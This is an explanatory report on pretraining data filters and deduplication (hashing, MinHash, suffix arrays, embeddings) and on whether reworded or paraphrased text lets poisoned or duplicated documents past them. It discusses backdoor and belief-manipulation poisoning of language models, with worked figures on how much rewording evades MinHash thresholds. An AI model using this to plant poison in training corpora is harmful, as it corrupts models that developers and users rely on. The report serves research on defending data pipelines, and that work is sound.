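# Reworded text and pretraining data filters: whether paraphrase lets poisoned or duplicated documents through

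## How web text becomes training data, and where rewording comes in

A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens, most of which come from web pages. This collection of text, called the pretraining corpus, is too large for any team to read, so developers use programs called pretraining data filters to clean the web text before training on it. The filters drop pages that are too short, too garbled or in the wrong language, as well as copies of pages already in the corpus.

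Rewording matters when software searches for copies, because the software mostly compares wording, which is easy to change. Anyone with a synonym tool or a language model can turn one page into a hundred that share its content but few of its sentences. If the filters let such pages through, one author could plant a false claim in a corpus hundreds of times, and one press release could count in training as hundreds of independent articles.

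### One page on its way into a corpus

A page on a local history site might contain an article about a lighthouse, along with a menu, a cookie notice and a few reader comments. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full account of what might happen to such a page, with document counts for most stages. Companies that sell models seldom describe their filters in such detail.

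First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, fetches the page. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive whose October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages. A new crawl appears about once a month, so the archive may hold dozens of copies of the lighthouse article. The Olmo developers started with 104 crawls from mid-2013 to late 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents.

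Text extraction then strips out the page's code, menu and cookie notice and keeps the prose. The choice of tool affects how well models perform. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a comparison of methods for building corpora, two dedicated extractors raised models' benchmark scores by at least 2.5 points over the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. Extraction does not reliably remove text written by visitors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated placing comments on crawled pages and found that most remained after extraction. Later filters mostly keep or drop whole documents, so a remaining comment is usually kept or dropped with the article above it.

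The Olmo pipeline next checks each page's web address against lists of banned words, mainly to keep out spam and pornography. This removed about 1% of the pool. It is a provenance check, meaning that it filters text by where it came from, whereas every later step examines the text itself.

Rules about a document's form remove the most documents. Many of these rules come from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes Gopher's limits on length, repetition and symbols as standard in modern pipelines. In *Olmo 3*, the length rules removed 103 billion documents, the symbol rules 56 billion and the repetition rules 32 billion. The repetition rules only look for repetition within a single document, so having copies elsewhere doesn't make a page any less likely to pass.

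The pipeline also filters documents by language. A small classifier estimates how likely each document is to be English, and the Olmo developers kept those that scored above 0.65. *OpenWebMath* (2023) explains that this step is needed because other parts of a pipeline work only for particular languages. By the end of these steps, 38.7 billion documents remained, about 15% of the original pool.

Deduplication took away three quarters of those, in three rounds:

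- The developers computed a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document's full text and kept one document per fingerprint. This cut the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion.
- They ran MinHash, a method that estimates how many short runs of words two documents share, and kept only the most recently crawled member of each group of close matches. That left 9.8 billion.
- They deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from inside the remaining documents, which removed 14% of the text but few whole documents.

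Two details of the MinHash round matter to anyone who plants text. The developers ran it separately on 32 slices of the corpus, so it didn't compare close matches in different slices, and as many as 32 versions of one page could remain. The round also keeps the newest version, so a slightly altered copy of the lighthouse article can displace the original if a crawler saves the copy after the original.

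The last step is a quality classifier, a fast statistical model that scores how closely a page resembles good training text. The Olmo developers trained theirs with chat transcripts, answers to instructions and explanations for beginners as good examples, and ordinary web text as the contrast. They sorted the corpus by topic and score, discarded the bottom 40% of each topic, and repeated the best pages up to seven times in training. The pipeline itself would therefore repeat a planted page that scored highly.

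The order of the stages varies. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) reports that the pipeline for the DCLM-Baseline corpus runs its quality classifier after deduplication because the classifier needs the most computing power, and that the pipeline for FineWeb, another large open corpus, filters by language before applying its quality rules.

### Filters built against bad text, not against bad intent

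Developers added these stages because models trained on the filtered text did better on benchmarks. Rae and colleagues justified theirs by showing that successive stages improved performance. The filters are good at removing spam, broken pages, error messages and duplicates, all of which make a model worse. But none of the stages was designed to detect clean, fluent text that someone wrote in order to change a model.

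In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what they describe as the assumption behind these filters, that a document's surface quality reflects its content. They took the texts from three published attacks on language models and classifiers, paired each with its clean original, and ran both through the same filters and public pipelines. The pass rates for poisoned and clean texts never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned texts passed more often. The researchers could test only public pipelines, so a company may well have checks that would have caught more. The filters that researchers can inspect measure form, and the attack texts had acceptable form, so the result fits the filters' design.

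### Why developers remove duplicates

The case for deduplication dates largely from 2021, when Lee, Ippolito and colleagues searched four standard datasets for repeated text (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*). One of them, a web corpus called C4, contained a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations 61,036 times, even though C4's makers had already tried to remove duplicates.

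Repetition of this kind leads models to memorise text. More than 1% of the text that models produced without a prompt was copied word for word from training data, and training on deduplicated data cut that rate tenfold. Repetition also wastes computing time, since deduplication made the datasets up to 19% smaller without making the models trained on them less accurate. Lee and colleagues also found that some of the repeated text appeared in both the training data and the test data, which inflates the test results.

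*Olmo 3* accepts these reasons but notes that pages appearing many times on the web tend to be slightly better than average, so deduplication discards a weak sign of quality. It removes the duplicates anyway, then uses the classifier to decide which pages to repeat.

Two people rarely express the same idea in identical words, so when Lee and colleagues found a long identical passage in two documents, they could infer that one had copied the other or that both had quoted a common source. But different wording is poor evidence that two documents were written independently, now that a machine can rewrite a page in seconds.

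### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

Suppose the lighthouse article contains the sentence "Harwick switched off its last lighthouse in 1974, after the ferry company moved south." Another page could repeat it in three ways.

| Kind of duplicate | The sentence on the other page |
|---|---|
| Exact | Harwick switched off its last lighthouse in 1974, after the ferry company moved south. |
| Near | Harwick switched off its last lighthouse in 1974, after the ferry operator moved south. |
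| Semantic | Once the ferries had left for a port farther down the coast, Harwick had no use for a working light, and in 1974 it shut down the only one it still had. |

An exact duplicate matches the original character for character or token for token. A near-duplicate, which some researchers call a "fuzzy duplicate", shares most of the original's wording. A semantic duplicate has the same meaning but may use different words, so a German translation would count as one.

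A hash catches only exact duplicates, because a single changed comma produces a different fingerprint. MinHash is designed to catch near-duplicates by looking for shared runs of words, but the text in the third row shares hardly any with the original. Software can also compare meaning by turning each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists embeddings beside MinHash as a common basis for deduplication, but none of the three deduplication rounds in *Olmo 3* uses them.

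Texts with similar wording can also differ in meaning. Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates that included two flight advertisements, identical except for the cities, countries, dates and number of flights. A filter based on wording treats the advertisements as copies, although they describe different journeys, and the two accounts of Harwick's lighthouse as unrelated.

### Poison, backdoors and belief manipulation

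Poison is text that someone places in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Researchers distinguish two forms by when the change appears.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. In one harmless demonstration, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to switch from English to German after the trigger (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers do not know which string to try.

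In belief manipulation, the poison makes the model favour a claim or an entity whenever the subject comes up. It needs no trigger, so it can affect any user who asks about that subject. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that always recommends one brand of printer over another.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. This held for every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker uploads one document 250 times, the first round of deduplication reduces it to a single copy, so the attacker needs 250 documents that differ from one another and still teach the model the same thing.

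### Two uses of rewording and three questions

Rewording can therefore disguise poisoned documents. An attacker writes a text meant to change a model, then rewords it until the copies no longer match one another. The attack succeeds if the planted behaviour or belief appears in the trained model.

Rewording can also multiply ordinary text when nobody intends to influence a model. Fifty travel sites might each run the lighthouse article through a rewriting tool to fill a page and sell advertising. Deduplication would have kept only one or a few outright copies, but all fifty reworded versions may enter the corpus. The relevant measurement in this case is how much each extra version adds to what the model retains. The two cases overlap in propaganda, where a network may rewrite articles for human readers and shift a model's answers as a side effect.

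A filter cannot simply discard all machine-reworded text, because developers reword training text themselves. Liang and colleagues treat rewriting as a regular stage of data preparation, and *Olmo 3* describes how a language model rewrote a 9.6-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens.

Whether rewording is a real weakness depends on three questions, and a yes to any one of them leaves the other two open.

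To test whether reworded text passes the filters, researchers measure a survival rate, the share of planted texts that remain after a given filter or chain of filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured such rates but did not train any models on the text they collected.

Reworded text that gets through the filters may or may not still affect the model. Souly and colleagues put their poison straight into the training data, so their result covers only what happens after filtering. A copy different enough to escape detection might also add much less to what the model learned from the original, which would defeat the purpose of rewording it.

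Content farms are an obvious place to look for reworded text in practice. These sites publish large amounts of cheap, often rewritten text for advertising money or propaganda. Finding reworded articles there would show that a supply of such text exists, but further evidence would be needed to show that the articles entered a corpus, or that anyone wrote them with language models in mind.

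## What duplicate detection measures

Anyone who knows a duplicate filter's settings can calculate roughly how much a text can be reworded before the filter stops matching it to the original. Most of these filters break a page into short runs of words and estimate how many of those runs another page shares. This overlap falls quickly as words change. If a writer replaces one word in ten at random, a standard measure of overlap drops from 1 to about 0.42, and a widely copied filter design would match the new version to the original about 1% of the time.

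### Hashes and repeated passages

The test that needs the least computation compares hashes of whole documents, which match only if the texts are identical. In *Olmo 3*, the MinHash round that followed this test would also have caught identical documents, but running the hash test first saved a great deal of computing time.

Developers can make hash matching slightly more tolerant of small differences by standardising the text first. For *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, the developers put all text in lower case, removed punctuation and standardised numbers before comparing the corpus with others. After these steps, a missing comma no longer changes the hash, but a changed word still does.

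Hashing only part of a document is no more robust. RealNews, a collection of news articles, excludes any article whose first 100 characters match those of an earlier one. Lee and colleagues still classed 13.6% of its articles as near-duplicates, and many of these were the same story on several sites with slightly different formatting.

To find a copied passage inside an otherwise different page, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array, which works as follows:

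1. Join all the documents into one long string.
2. List every suffix of that string, meaning the text from each position to the end.
3. Sort the suffixes alphabetically, so that passages with the same opening end up next to each other.
4. Compare neighbours in the list. If two of them share their first 50 tokens, delete the repeated passage from one of the documents.

The sorted suffixes of "banana", for example, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word. The software stores only each suffix's starting position, which keeps the list small enough to handle.

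In the web corpus C4, 7.2% of tokens belonged to a repeated passage of at least 50 tokens. But changing a single token breaks a matching run. If someone changed a random 5% of the tokens in a 500-token article, nearly two unbroken runs of 50 tokens or more would remain on average. The filter would delete those runs and leave most of the article in place. With 10% of the tokens changed, only about one article in five would still contain such a run.

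### n-grams and Jaccard similarity

Near-duplicate detection asks how much two documents overlap as a whole. The software slides a window along each text and records every run of n consecutive words, called an n-gram. It then calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of n-grams, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top of the fraction is the number of distinct n-grams that both texts contain, and the bottom is the number of distinct n-grams found in either. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no n-gram in common score 0.

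The sentence "Harwick switched off its last lighthouse in 1974, after the ferry company moved south" has 14 words and therefore ten 5-grams. Replacing "company" with "operator" changes the three 5-grams that contain the word. The two versions share seven of 13 distinct 5-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 7/13, or about 0.54. Changing a word in the middle of a longer text alters five 5-grams, but each is a smaller share of the total.

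The fully reworded sentence, which begins "Once the ferries had left for a port farther down the coast", shares no 5-gram with the original, so it scores 0, the same as an unrelated sentence about tax returns would.

### How MinHash avoids comparing every pair

The nearly 13 billion documents that remained in the Olmo pool after hashing form about 80 billion billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash replaces each document with a short signature, and a technique called locality-sensitive hashing picks out the pairs whose signatures partly agree. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a typical version:

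1. Turn every 5-gram in a document into a number with a hash function, and keep only the smallest number.
2. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions. The 112 smallest numbers form the document's signature.
3. Cut the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers each.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.

The smallest number acts as a random draw from all the n-grams in the two texts. The two documents produce the same smallest number when they share the n-gram drawn, which happens with probability exactly J. The proportion of the 112 numbers that agree therefore estimates J, with a standard error of about 0.04 when J is 0.8. *Mash*, a paper on software that uses MinHash to compare genomes, points out that this error depends on the size of the signature, not the length of the input.

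The chance of a match follows in a few steps. One number agrees with probability J, so all r numbers in a band agree with probability Jʳ. The band fails to match with probability 1 − Jʳ, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ. The chance that at least one band matches is therefore:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With FineWeb's 14 bands of eight, the chance of detecting a pair is 56% at J = 0.7, 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. Penedo and colleagues say the settings target documents that are at least 75% similar, but there is no sharp cutoff there. *RefinedGAW* uses the same settings and notes that they do not guarantee finding a pair above the threshold.

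Chance partly determines whether duplicate detection catches documents whose similarity is near the threshold. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes an Armenian corpus, compares two deduplication programs run on the same text with matching band settings. The programs agreed on 99.2% of documents in a sample of 100,000. Clusters of duplicates that both programs found had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for clusters that only one found.

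More hash functions give a sharper cutoff but take more computing time and storage. Lee and colleagues used 9,000, in 450 bands of 20, which matches 99.5% of pairs at J = 0.8 and very few at 0.6. Penedo and colleagues chose the smaller signature to save both time and storage. Even with compact signatures, the index for five billion documents takes up 23 terabytes, Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2024) estimate in *LSHBloom*.

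### Checking the matches

FineWeb's pipeline accepts every band match as a duplicate. Other pipelines treat a match as a candidate and test it again, partly because many candidates are less similar than intended. In *RefinedGAW*'s comparisons with other corpora, only 19% to 67% of the MinHash candidates had a true Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more. *Olmo 3* checks for this by calculating the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair.

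Lee and colleagues used edit similarity instead. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens that turns one into the other. Edit similarity scales this by the length of the longer text:

EditSim(x, y) = 1 − EditDistance(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

They kept a match if the result was above 0.8. Counting words as tokens, the two lighthouse sentences that differ in one word score 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93, although their Jaccard similarity is only 0.54. Scattered word changes lower edit similarity much less than Jaccard similarity, because each substitution counts as one edit but can change as many as five 5-grams. This makes little difference in these pipelines because the edit test runs only on pairs that MinHash has already proposed, so it can reject matches but not add them.

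### How much rewording prevents a match

The effect of changing words has a simple formula if each word changes independently with probability p. An n-gram survives only if none of its n words changes, so the share that survives is:

s = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each text has L n-grams, the two share sL of them. The number of different n-grams in the two texts together is 2L − sL, which gives:

J = s / (2 − s)

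This calculation comes from genetics. *Skmer*, a paper on identifying species from small DNA samples, uses it in reverse, starting with the short sequences two genomes share to estimate how many of their letters differ.

For 5-grams and a 5% chance that each word changes, s = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and J ≈ 0.63. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of rewording, and the formula for band matches applied to the 5-gram results.

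| Words changed | J, 5-grams | Match with FineWeb's settings | Match with Lee and colleagues' settings | J, 13-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.78 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 97% | over 99.9% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 30% | 4% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 1% | below 0.01% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.20 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.03 |

The settings that use more computation catch more of the copies with 2% of their words changed but fewer of those with 5% changed. Lee and colleagues designed them to separate pairs above the threshold from pairs below it, so they are working as intended when they miss a copy with 5% of its words changed, which falls below the threshold.

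Longer n-grams make a filter stricter about what counts as a copy. Rae and colleagues used 13-grams for Gopher's training data and removed one of any two documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8. By the formula, changing 1% of the words at random lowers a copy's similarity to 0.78, slightly below that limit.

The percentages in the table apply to one copy and its source. Someone who plants text needs many copies, and these must also avoid matching each other. Two copies made separately from one source, each with 5% of its words changed, differ from each other in almost 10% of their words. FineWeb's settings would match such a pair about 1.5% of the time. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were sufficient for a backdoor. In a set of 250 copies, each would match nearly four others on average.

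Penedo and colleagues link these matches in chains. If A matches C and C matches B, all three go into one cluster, and the filter keeps one of them at random. Light rewording is therefore less effective at getting copies past the filter when there are many of them than the figure for one pair suggests. With 10% of the words changed in each copy, the effect of chaining disappears, since only about one copy in 70 would match any other.

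A filter can find duplicates only among the documents it compares. Penedo and colleagues initially deduplicated all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots together, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. In a 2013 snapshot, the text the filter kept was worse than the text it removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so copies in different snapshots were no longer compared, and the models improved.

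They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. If so, developers who care only about benchmark scores have little reason to search harder for small groups of similar pages. Some developers do compare documents across batches. *PUFFER*, by Yang, Aldape and Millidge, describes a system that checks each new dataset against everything already in the corpus. The AI company Zyphra uses it on more than 30 billion documents.

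### Where real rewriting departs from the formula

The formula assumes that every change is a substitution, that changes fall at random, and that no n-gram occurs twice. Human editors and language models do not change words this way.

In practice, changes cluster. Names, figures and quotations tend to stay the same, while the sentences around them may change completely. Clustered changes leave more n-grams intact than the same number of scattered changes. In a 1,000-word article, changing 100 words at random positions gives J ≈ 0.42. If the 100 words form one rewritten paragraph, J is about 0.81, and FineWeb's settings match the copy about 94% of the time.

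*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) compared 63 pairs of real news articles derived from the same source with 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event. When one pair of each kind was compared, the pair with a common source had the higher 5-gram Jaccard similarity about 90% of the time, because some derived articles kept long passages. That is much better than we would expect from the formula for thorough rewording. The task is also easier than deduplication, since ranking two pairs correctly does not require either to reach a threshold of 0.75 or 0.8.

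Changes to a text can also be spread more evenly than random changes would be. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how models memorise altered text, compared random replacements with evenly spaced ones and measured the longest passage that any two altered copies still shared. Even spacing leaves fewer long shared passages for a suffix array to find.

Language models usually do more than replace words when they rewrite text. Reordering whole sentences barely changes Jaccard similarity because it breaks n-grams only where sentences meet, but it can lower edit similarity considerably. Restructuring each sentence can remove nearly all the original 5-grams while keeping every fact.

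Yet paraphrasing usually leaves some runs of words intact. To test a search tool, *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) had GPT-5.4 paraphrase sentences of 20 to 50 words from a set of 10,000 web documents, using new vocabulary and phrasing. A search method limited to exact matches still traced 65.5% of the paraphrases to the right document. One distinctive phrase may be enough to identify a source among 10,000 documents, but it adds almost nothing to Jaccard similarity, so most of these paraphrases could be traceable and still pass a duplicate filter.

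Adding or cutting text also lowers the similarity score, even when nobody rewords anything. If a site copies an article word for word and adds the same amount of new text, the two pages have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5, and FineWeb's settings match them only about 5% of the time. A suffix array would find the copied part easily. Huang (2025), in *Improve MinhashLSH for Deduplication on Large Scale Dataset*, tested MinHash with a threshold of 0.8 on 1,500 documents that included exact, cut and modified copies. Nearly everything it flagged was a duplicate, but it found only 54% of the duplicates.

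### Comparing meaning with embeddings

To compare meaning, developers use an encoder, a neural network that turns each text into an embedding. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies the two texts' vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. The filter treats two texts as duplicates if their score exceeds a threshold that the developer picks.

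Measures of wording and meaning can give very different results for the same pair of texts. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), researchers had a language model rephrase human-written documents. The average cosine similarity between each original and its rephrased version was above 0.93, but the Jaccard similarity of their vocabularies was below 0.6. This Jaccard measure compares single words regardless of order, so the 5-gram similarity was almost certainly much lower.

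Embeddings have the opposite weakness to n-grams. They can match texts that aren't copies, because people who write independently about the same event produce texts with similar meanings. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* reports median cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.98 for articles that a language model had rewritten and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports, depending on the encoder and dataset. A threshold set where these ranges overlap will either miss some copies or delete some independent reporting. Khan and colleagues also call embedding methods prohibitively expensive for billions of documents.

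### Two pipelines from November 2026

Both approaches are in current use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model, the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. The model's pretraining pipeline removes exact copies by hash, uses MinHash on token n-grams to find candidate near-duplicates, and then checks the candidates by edit distance. It sometimes skips the edit-distance check for very long documents and highly repetitive clusters. The MinHash and edit-distance stages cut the web text from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion.

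The Beam developers ran a similar check on the tasks used in later training, comparing runs of seven characters. They write that this method "does not assess semantic similarity" and that paraphrases and translations can score low. The same limit applies to their web filter, which also starts from n-grams. They did use embeddings to look for paraphrases of test questions among their programming problems, a far smaller collection than the web.

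In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) deduplicated the training data for a model small enough to run on a phone. They removed exact copies by hash, then compared sentence embeddings and dropped documents whose cosine similarity exceeded 0.92. This removed 11.6% of the tokens in a pool drawn from 194 sources.

The percentage is weak evidence of which method finds more copies, because Beam's developers started with a far larger web pool, while Zhao and colleagues mostly started with public datasets, several of which other developers had already deduplicated. Most of what Zhao and colleagues removed was overlap between datasets built from Common Crawl, which would include the same pages collected more than once. They do not report how much of it was reworded text. A cosine threshold of 0.92 also corresponds to different degrees of similarity with different encoders, so it is not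 directly comparable to the ranges measured for news articles.

### What the mathematics settles

In an n-gram filter, two texts with no n-grams in common have a Jaccard similarity of 0 by definition, even if they mean the same thing. A paraphrase that shares no n-grams with the original therefore gets the same score as an unrelated page, and no threshold can separate them. Adding hash functions only makes the estimate of that score more precise. Using shorter n-grams would increase the overlap between a paraphrase and its original, but also between unrelated pages, which often share phrases such as "one of the most".

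The formulas cannot predict how much of the original wording a rewriting tool will keep. Under the random-change model, a synonym tool that replaces 3% of the words produces copies with J ≈ 0.75, and FineWeb's settings would catch about three in four of them. A language model asked for a thorough rewrite might leave hardly any 5-grams intact, or it might keep every quotation and half the sentences. Researchers have to test actual rewrites against the filters developers use.

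## Laboratory tests of reworded text against duplicate filters

In laboratory tests, paraphrases score well below the similarity thresholds of 0.75 or 0.8 that duplicate filters use. In a small test on 200 short passages, *HaloMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks for embeddings, found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.86 after light edits, which replaced up to about 10% of the tokens, and 0.30 after paraphrasing. The paraphrases scored this low even though the researchers compared runs of five characters, roughly the length of one word, which counts shared vocabulary that a filter based on five-word runs would ignore.

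Hashing and n-gram methods miss many altered copies. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compared both with neural networks on 27,210 articles from historical news wires, with 122,876 known pairs of duplicates, and found that the neural networks did clearly better. *RETSim* (2023) introduced a benchmark of texts altered by typos, changed words and edited paragraphs, because earlier benchmarks had not tested such changes systematically. *DecomposeRL* (2026) reports that MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 failed to identify paraphrased claims in a fact-checking dataset, so the developers also compared embeddings.

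None of these studies tested whether a filter would find text planted in a pretraining corpus. The closest experiment comes from copyright research.

### An invented pie in ten million tokens

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for copyright holders to find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. The owner of a website hides text about an invented fact in its pages as a "data watermark". If a model can later state the fact, its training data probably included those pages. Earlier data watermarks repeated one string many times, which makes them easy to filter out. Cui and colleagues instead spread the fact across texts with different wording.

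Their main example was "Heritage Pie", a supposed Argentine dessert of pheasant, okra and papaya. Each time they gave a language model the name and attributes, it wrote a new text. The texts are semantic duplicates but not rewordings of a single source.

The researchers tested three filters on the first 10 million tokens of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. In separate experiments, they planted the pie texts and two older kinds of watermark in this sample before filtering it.

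| Planted text | Exact-match filter | Highest edit similarity (limit 0.8) | Frequency-and-loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random string of 10 characters, 10 copies | Missed | 0.29 | Detected |
| One English passage of 100 tokens, 25 copies | About half removed | 0.63 | Detected |
| 25 different texts about the pie, 100 tokens each | Missed | 0.48 | Missed |

The exact-match filter looks for shared runs of 50 tokens. The longest run the pie texts shared was "The Heritage Pie is a", which occurred five times. The filter removed only about half of the identical passages because the researchers ran it in a single pass. A filter that kept one copy of each passage would have removed 24 of the 25.

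The second test applied the rule from Lee and colleagues, which flags two documents as near-duplicates if they have a MinHash match and an edit similarity above 0.8. No pair of pie texts came close to the limit. Neither did the documents with identical passages, because the researchers had inserted those passages into existing documents of about 300 words that otherwise differed. Putting a copy inside a longer document was therefore enough to pass the near-duplicate test, whereas the exact-match result depended on wording.

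Cui and colleagues designed the third filter for a developer who is trying to remove watermarks. It counts how often each run of 5, 10 or 20 tokens occurs and uses a small language model to measure the run's loss, meaning how badly the model predicts it. The repeated watermarks stood out so clearly from normal text that a simple classifier could find them. The pie texts had the same range of frequencies and losses as the rest of Dolma, so a filter strict enough to remove them would also have removed much of the corpus.

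The researchers present this filter as a proof of concept, and a determined developer could try other methods. For instance, the developer could search for rare names that appear in many documents. This might find the pie texts, which all contain the same invented name, but it would also find texts about new products and minor public figures.

The test also leaves out the kind of rewording that content farms are likely to use. Cui and colleagues had a language model paraphrase a single pie text for their training experiments, and their published example keeps several of the original phrases. But they report filter results only for the texts written separately, which probably share less wording. A set of 25 texts contains 300 pairs, while a set of 1,000, the number they planted in their largest training run, contains almost 500,000, so the larger set is much more likely to include two texts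 that resemble each other by chance.

### What the models remembered

To find out whether models learned the planted fact, Cui and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters from scratch on 100 million tokens of Dolma plus the pie texts. They compared each model's loss on the planted fact with its loss on 1,000 altered versions, such as one that placed the pie's origin in France:

z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the altered versions) / standard deviation of those losses

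A z-score below −1.7 means the model predicts the planted version unusually well. A score that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With 256 or more planted texts, the z-scores fell below −1.7 at every text length the researchers tried.

They also compared four levels of variety:

- identical copies of one text
- paraphrases of one text
- separate texts about the same facts
- separate texts in different styles, such as news articles, blog posts and forum discussions

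The model memorized the fact less strongly when the wording varied more, because it couldn't rely on repeated word patterns. The gap narrowed as the number of texts increased, until all four levels of variety gave broadly similar results. In these small models, someone who varied the wording to avoid a filter could make up for the weaker effect by planting more texts. Adding ordinary text to the corpus, up to a billion tokens, also weakened the memory.

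The largest test used OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. The researchers trained it on another 100 million tokens of Dolma and 1,000 texts about the pie, which gave a z-score of −5.4. After they fine-tuned it on trivia questions, the z-score was still −4.6. When they asked the model about the pie, it gave the right country or ingredient 76.5% of the time on average.

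That is strong recall, but the pie texts made up roughly half a percent of the additional training data and came at the very end of pretraining. A thousand texts scattered across trillions of tokens would be a much smaller share. *Perturb Your Data* (2025), a later study of copyright tracing with paraphrases, used datasets that each made up less than 0.001% of the corpus. It still found a measurable trace after 5 billion tokens of additional training, though a statistical trace is weaker evidence of influence than correct answers to questions.

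Cui and colleagues ran the filter test and the training experiments separately, so they never trained a model on what was left of a corpus after filtering. They also chose a subject that no other text mentioned, so nothing contradicted the planted fact. Someone trying to change what a model says about a well-known company would have to outweigh everything else in the corpus about it.

### Reworded test questions

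The same filtering problem arises by accident when training data includes questions from benchmarks, the fixed tests that developers use to measure models. This overlap inflates scores, so developers search the training data for the questions and remove any they find. This process, called decontamination, usually relies on matching text. For example, OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for shared runs of 13 words and GPT-4's for shared strings of 50 characters.

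In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested such checks on reworded and translated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. For each of three subjects, they combined 100 pairs of matching questions with 100 random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 if the method finds every match with no false alarms and 0 if it finds no matches. The table gives the range across the three subjects.

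| Method | Unaltered questions | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-grams | 0.82 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from an encoder for questions and answers | 0.98 to 0.995 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual encoder | 0.94 to 1 | 0.11 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Embeddings, then a language model | 1 | 0.94 to 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

The zeros for 10-grams occur partly because the rewording process included a check that each new version escaped overlap detection. They show that such versions are easy to produce, but not how many ordinary paraphrases would escape.

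The embedding results depended heavily on the subject. The multilingual encoder scored 0.99 on reworded sociology questions but only 0.11 on US history. Different questions resemble each other more closely in some subjects than in others, so no single similarity threshold works for every subject.

Yang and colleagues' own method, the last row of the table, uses embeddings to find the training examples most similar to each test question, then uses a strong language model such as GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a reworded version of the question. Judging a few candidates per question is practical for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, but checking every document in a web corpus against its nearest neighbours would take billions of judgements.

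The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8% to as much as 89.9% on MMLU, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These figures are close to a worst case, because for MMLU the model went through the reworded test 16 times, whereas in pretraining a reworded question would be mixed with trillions of tokens of other text.

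They then searched real datasets with their method. In a sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, they found reworded versions of 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems. They found 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training examples written by an OpenAI model. Such contamination can be unintentional, since programmers and language models keep producing the same standard exercises.

Some developers have adopted checks based on meaning. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), citing Yang and colleagues, describes removing from a mathematical corpus any document with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to a benchmark question or answer. This removed less than 0.002% of documents, which is weak evidence that reworded questions are rare, because most of the source datasets had already been decontaminated and only very similar documents exceed 0.9.

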